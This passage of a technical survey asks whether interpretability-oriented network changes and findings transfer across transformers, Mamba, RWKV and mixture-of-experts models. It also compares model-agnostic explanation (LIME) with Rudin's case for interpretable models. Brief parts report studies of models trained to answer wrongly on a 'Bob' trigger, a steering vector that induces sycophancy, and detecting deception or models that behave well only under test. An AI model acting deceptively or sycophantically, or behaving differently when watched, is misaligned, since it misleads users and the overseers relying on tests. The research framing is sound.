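| Concept bottleneck | Any layer the designer can resize | Convolutional networks, transformers | Each model needs new tests for leakage |
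| Concept whitening | Batch normalisation | Convolutional networks | Transformers usually normalise each token separately |
| Sums of readable parts | Final vector and a linear last step | Transformers | The design barely changes, but each model learns its own parts |

The third column shows only what researchers have tried, and more is possible. For example, sparse weights would work in any model family, but training them takes so much compute that few groups have done it, even with transformers.

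### How different the families are

Many current systems are variations on the transformer, which weakens the second premise. Barez and colleagues note that many recent language models are transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, and that diffusion models may use a transformer as their backbone. A change that needs only a final vector and a linear last step can be applied to all of these. Steerling's concept module, for example, worked on two kinds of transformer.

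Recurrent models, which replace attention with a running memory, are less similar to transformers, but some are closer than others. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) describes two of them. Each layer of RWKV has one block that mixes information across tokens and another that acts much like a transformer's MLP, so it is clear where to apply a change designed for MLP neurons. Mamba, a state-space model, does both jobs in a single block.

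Even a component that two model families share can behave differently in each. Barez and colleagues point out that changing an activation in a mixture-of-experts model may change which experts the later layers select. Suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.10, but by only 0.04 when the researcher holds those later choices fixed. The other 0.06 comes from the routers sending tokens to different experts. A researcher who ran the usual ablation test without this control would overestimate the neuron's direct effect.

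### Similar features in different architectures

If readability depended entirely on the component, researchers should find different features in different architectures. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared a small transformer, Pythia-160M, with Mamba-130M. (This is not the Wang who led the B-cos language model work.) The two models share a tokenizer and training dataset, so architecture is the main difference between them.

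The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after every layer of both models, then ran the models on a million tokens. For each feature in Pythia, they found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated with it most closely. They also made two comparisons that left the architecture alone:

| What Pythia's features were compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second set of autoencoders for the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
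| A Pythia model trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

So changing the architecture made little more difference than changing the random start. The comparison slightly favours Mamba, which has twice as many layers and so offered twice as many candidates for each match. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match with a correlation above 0.95, but these were mostly simple features that respond to one kind of token, such as a suffix or a punctuation mark. Any model with that tokenizer would probably need them. For more complex features, the correlation was usually between 0.3 and 0.8.

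Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report a more dramatic result, that 99.98% of Mamba-130m's features align with a feature in Pythia-70m. But they acknowledge that they have no baseline for chance, and without one the figure doesn't show how similar the models are. They scored each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens on which both are active by the number on which at least one is. They counted any score above 0.35 as aligned, a threshold they chose after seeing that the best matches scored between 0.23 and 0.41. If two features are each active on 100 tokens, a score of 0.41 means they have 58 tokens in common. Two unrelated features that were each active on half of all tokens would score 0.33 by chance.

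Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) made the best comparison so far between mixture-of-experts and dense models, in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. They trained a five-layer model of each kind on the same text. Then they trained a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for two models. Each feature has a direction in each model, and counts as shared if the two directions have similar lengths. The crosscoder found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model.

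For many of the shared features, however, the two directions were unrelated or even opposite. Chaudhari and colleagues found the same problem with a standard crosscoder, and concluded that it overestimates how much the models share. That conclusion may be right, but the directions are poor evidence for it, because two separately trained models can have differently rotated residual streams. A feature they share can therefore point in different directions in the two models. A better reason for caution is that the researchers have not yet examined what the features mean.

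Paulo and colleagues took a different approach and tried three post hoc tools, all designed for transformers, on recurrent models:

- Steering adds a vector to the residual stream to make a behaviour more likely. The largest change in a behaviour's probability was about 0.15 in a Mamba model, compared with 0.2 in a similar transformer trained on the same dataset.
- The tuned lens reads a guess at the next token from each layer. As in transformers, the guesses improved steadily from layer to layer.
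- Linear probes looked for the correct answer inside models that the researchers had trained to answer wrongly whenever a prompt mentioned "Bob". The probes could usually find it, even though the models gave the wrong answer.

All three tools read the residual stream. Mamba and RWKV also have one, so the same methods worked on those models, but the researchers had to refit each tool for each model.

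These studies make it plausible that a readable transformer and a readable Mamba would represent many of the same things. But none of them altered a network to make it readable, so they don't show that a change that gives a transformer readable neurons would do the same for Mamba.

### Why matching features can have different circuits

Models can have features in common without having matching neurons. Wang and colleagues also matched Pythia's MLP neurons with their nearest equivalents in Mamba and found almost no similarity. This fits the study of 12 language models by de Varda and colleagues, in which the original axes matched hardly better than randomly rotated ones.

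The circuits can differ too, even when the features correlate, because correlation compares only when features are active, not how the models compute them. For example, two models might each have a feature for "inside a quotation". One uses attention to look back for an opening mark, while the other keeps a number in memory that switches between 0 and 1 at every quotation mark. On short, tidy passages, the two features would have identical activations and a correlation of 1.

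The two models fail on different texts, however. The first may lose track of a long quotation, because with the attention scores from the earlier string-closing example, the opening mark would receive only 13% of the attention if there were 1,000 other tokens. The second model doesn't have this problem, but a stray mark, such as the inch sign in 6", would make it treat ordinary text as a quotation until the next mark. A researcher who studied only the first model would not predict the second model's error.

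Wang and colleagues found a milder version of this in real models. After a text containing "Ada Lovelace", both Pythia and Mamba can predict "Lovelace" when "Ada" appears again. In a transformer such as Pythia, one attention head records on the "Lovelace" token that the previous token was "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, a second head finds the token with that record and copies it. Mamba has no attention heads. Instead, a convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, combines "Ada" and "Lovelace", and the model writes the pair into its memory one token after "Lovelace". It retrieves the pair at the second "Ada". When the researchers replaced the memory of one layer at a time, layer 17 of 24 had by far the largest effect.

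The researchers describe this as the same algorithm, which is fair at a high level. But the list of heads to ablate in the transformer is no use in Mamba, and the information appears one token after "Lovelace" rather than at that token. Barez and colleagues call this kind of similarity weak universality, meaning that models converge on similar algorithms even if they represent them differently. Strong universality would mean that the representations converge too. They consider the evidence for strong universality thinner, and recent studies have found some of it fragile.

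A recurrent model's memory can also hold information in a form that tools built for transformers don't fit. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) studied Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer in the hybrid model Qwen3.5. For each token, the layer adds a table to its memory, made by multiplying each number in one list by every number in another. For example, (1, 2) and (3, 1) give a table with the rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). The features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder are single lists, so they can't replace such a table. Young therefore trained an autoencoder whose features are tables of the same kind.

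To test these features, Young replaced one of the model's own tables with the most active feature. At 92.4% of the positions tested, this changed the model's prediction less than deleting the table did. This is a fairly weak test, but the method also passed it in a different recurrent model, Mamba-2, at 88.1% of positions. In a larger version of Qwen3.5, it did no better than chance. When Young retrained the autoencoder on the same model from different random starts, fewer than 1% of the features were the same.

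Researchers can transfer some findings between model families with enough effort. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They took a vector that makes Llama sycophantic, found the shared features closest to it, and combined the corresponding directions in Qwen. Adding the combined direction to Qwen made it sycophantic in a very similar way.

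Because ordinary crosscoders tend to find shared features, Jiralerspong and Bricken also reserved some features for each model alone. One feature they found only in Qwen controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one they found only in Llama controlled claims of American superiority. Both models are transformers, so these differences probably come from their training data. Findings can therefore fail to carry over for reasons other than architecture.

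### Moving a TopK gate into Mamba

A thought experiment makes the first three premises more concrete. Suppose a developer wants to give Mamba the Sparse Transformer's TopK gate, which keeps only the K strongest neurons in each MLP layer. Wang and colleagues remark that Mamba has "hardly a counterpart of MLP neurons", so the first task is to find somewhere to put it. Leaving out some details, a Mamba block computes

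output = W_o × (s ∘ g)

where ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The list g depends only on the current token's residual stream, while s also depends on the block's memory, h. At token i, the memory is

hᵢ = a(cᵢ) ∘ hᵢ₋₁ + b(cᵢ)

where c is the block's input after the convolution, a determines how much of the old memory to keep, and b is what the block adds.

The gate could act on c, g or the product s ∘ g. Applying it to c would not keep the memory sparse. Suppose K is 1 and the memory retains 90% of its contents at each step. If one token writes (1, 0) and the next writes (0, 1), the memory becomes (0.9, 1), so both entries are active. Setting parts of c to zero would also change how much the model forgets, because a depends on c.

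The product s ∘ g is the closest match to the transformer's neurons, since it comes just before the final matrix. However, its entries can be negative, which can't happen in the Sparse Transformer because the gate there comes after a ReLU. Suppose s is (2, −1, 0.5) and g is (1, 3, 0.2), so the product is (2, −3, 0.1). With K = 1, keeping the largest value gives (2, 0, 0), but keeping the value furthest from zero gives (0, −3, 0). The second rule seems better, because −3 has more effect on the output. With that rule, the properties of the Sparse Transformer fare as follows:

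| Property in the transformer | After the move to Mamba |
|---|---|
| The layer's output is a sum of at most K fixed vectors | Kept |
| The neurons have a privileged basis | Kept, because the block multiplies entry by entry |
| A neuron set to zero passes nothing on | Lost, because the memory behind that entry can still affect later tokens |
| A neuron's activity depends only on the current residual stream | Lost, because it also depends on the memory |
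| The extra width needed to keep the loss constant | Check again |
| Few neurons never fire | Check again |
| People or language models can describe the neurons accurately | Check again |
| Small circuits preserve most of a prediction | Search again, including the memory at earlier tokens |

The two lost properties matter most. A Mamba block could store several features together in one memory entry while the gate hides it, then use them many tokens later. Something similar happened with SoLU, where information bypassed the part of the network that the researchers were reading. The developer would probably need a second restriction, this one on the memory. In RWKV, the gate could go in the MLP-like block, and much less would change.

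### What rebuilding costs

The fourth premise is true of nearly every alteration, but the amount of training required varies enormously, from very large for sparse weights to modest for some conversions of trained networks. These conversions all started from a trained network of the same basic design, so they avoid training from scratch only within a model family. None of them moved trained weights from one family to another.

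Validation work is harder to reuse. Even converting a model to sparse attention changed which heads mattered most, so researchers could not rely on the old list of important heads. A developer who moves to a new model family has to repeat the tests for faithfulness, leakage or hidden superposition, and may first have to adapt them.

### Should an explanation depend on the model?

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, cite similar practical drawbacks to argue for leaving models unchanged. Developers often replace their models, and anyone who relies on an interpretable model is "locked-in" to it and its style of explanation, even if a more accurate model appears. Users may also have to learn how to read a new model's explanations. A model-agnostic method avoids both problems because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

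Their own method is called LIME, and Gunning and Aha cite their work as an example of model induction, DARPA's black-box strategy. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to copies that are close to the original. It chooses the simple model that minimises

unfaithfulness near the input + complexity

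Suppose a classifier reads "This is not bad" and gives these probabilities that a review is positive, depending on which words remain:

| Words kept | Classifier | Best linear explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| only "bad" | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| only "not" | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If all four versions count equally, the best linear explanation is 0.25 + 0.3 × not + 0.1 × bad. It would work the same way for any classifier, which is what Ribeiro and colleagues want. But it makes "bad" look like a positive word, when only the combination is positive, and it is wrong by 0.25 for every version. Giving more weight to the original sentence would reduce the error for that sentence but increase it for other versions. Ribeiro and colleagues report a real explanation of this kind, in which both "not" and "bad" had positive weights.

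Rudin (2018), who also worked on concept whitening, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices, and that developers should design models that are interpretable from the start. A separate explanation can't be completely faithful, because one that matched the model on every input could replace it. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate.

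The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that some fields need exact explanations for legal or ethical reasons, and that an interpretable model may be preferable when it is just as accurate. The disagreement is mainly about how often interpretable models are that accurate. Rudin's examples come from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision. Equal accuracy is much harder to achieve in general-purpose language models. Gao and colleagues report in their survey that researchers have tested most readable designs only at small or moderate scale.

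Replacing a model is less trivial than Ribeiro and colleagues suggest. The developer can run the same post hoc method on the new model, but can't assume that it is still reliable. Nishankar and colleagues later found with image networks that a method that worked on one model may be a poor choice for another.

Rudin's objection also applies to newer tools for examining a model's internals. Barez and colleagues warn that a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can contain features and circuits that the original network doesn't have. But altering the network only partly solves this problem, since most of Steerling-8B also remains unexplained.

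It is also unclear how much access to the internals helps in practice. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which AI agents tried to predict how a model would behave if its situation changed. The agents did no better with tools that read the model's activations than they did by reading its transcripts. But researchers have used activations to detect deceptive behaviour that standard behavioural tests missed. A black-box method is probably good enough for many everyday questions, but it is a poor choice for checking whether a model behaves well only during tests.

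### Do any widely used models have such alterations?

Barez and colleagues wrote in 2026 that deployed systems still use conventional dense architectures without built-in interpretability. "Dense" is a simplification, since they also note that mixture-of-experts models are common. Steerling-8B is public, but there is no sign that it is used nearly as widely as the leading language models.

Some widely used components resemble changes made for explainability, but developers adopted them for other reasons. Many language models use gated activation functions such as SwiGLU, which multiply each neuron's value by a second number that can suppress it. Gao and colleagues include these among methods that encourage sparsity, but note that they don't enforce it. Mixture-of-experts layers are another example. ResNet, one of the most common image networks, ends with the same averaging and linear layer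 as class activation mapping, so anyone can draw an exact class activation map for it without retraining.
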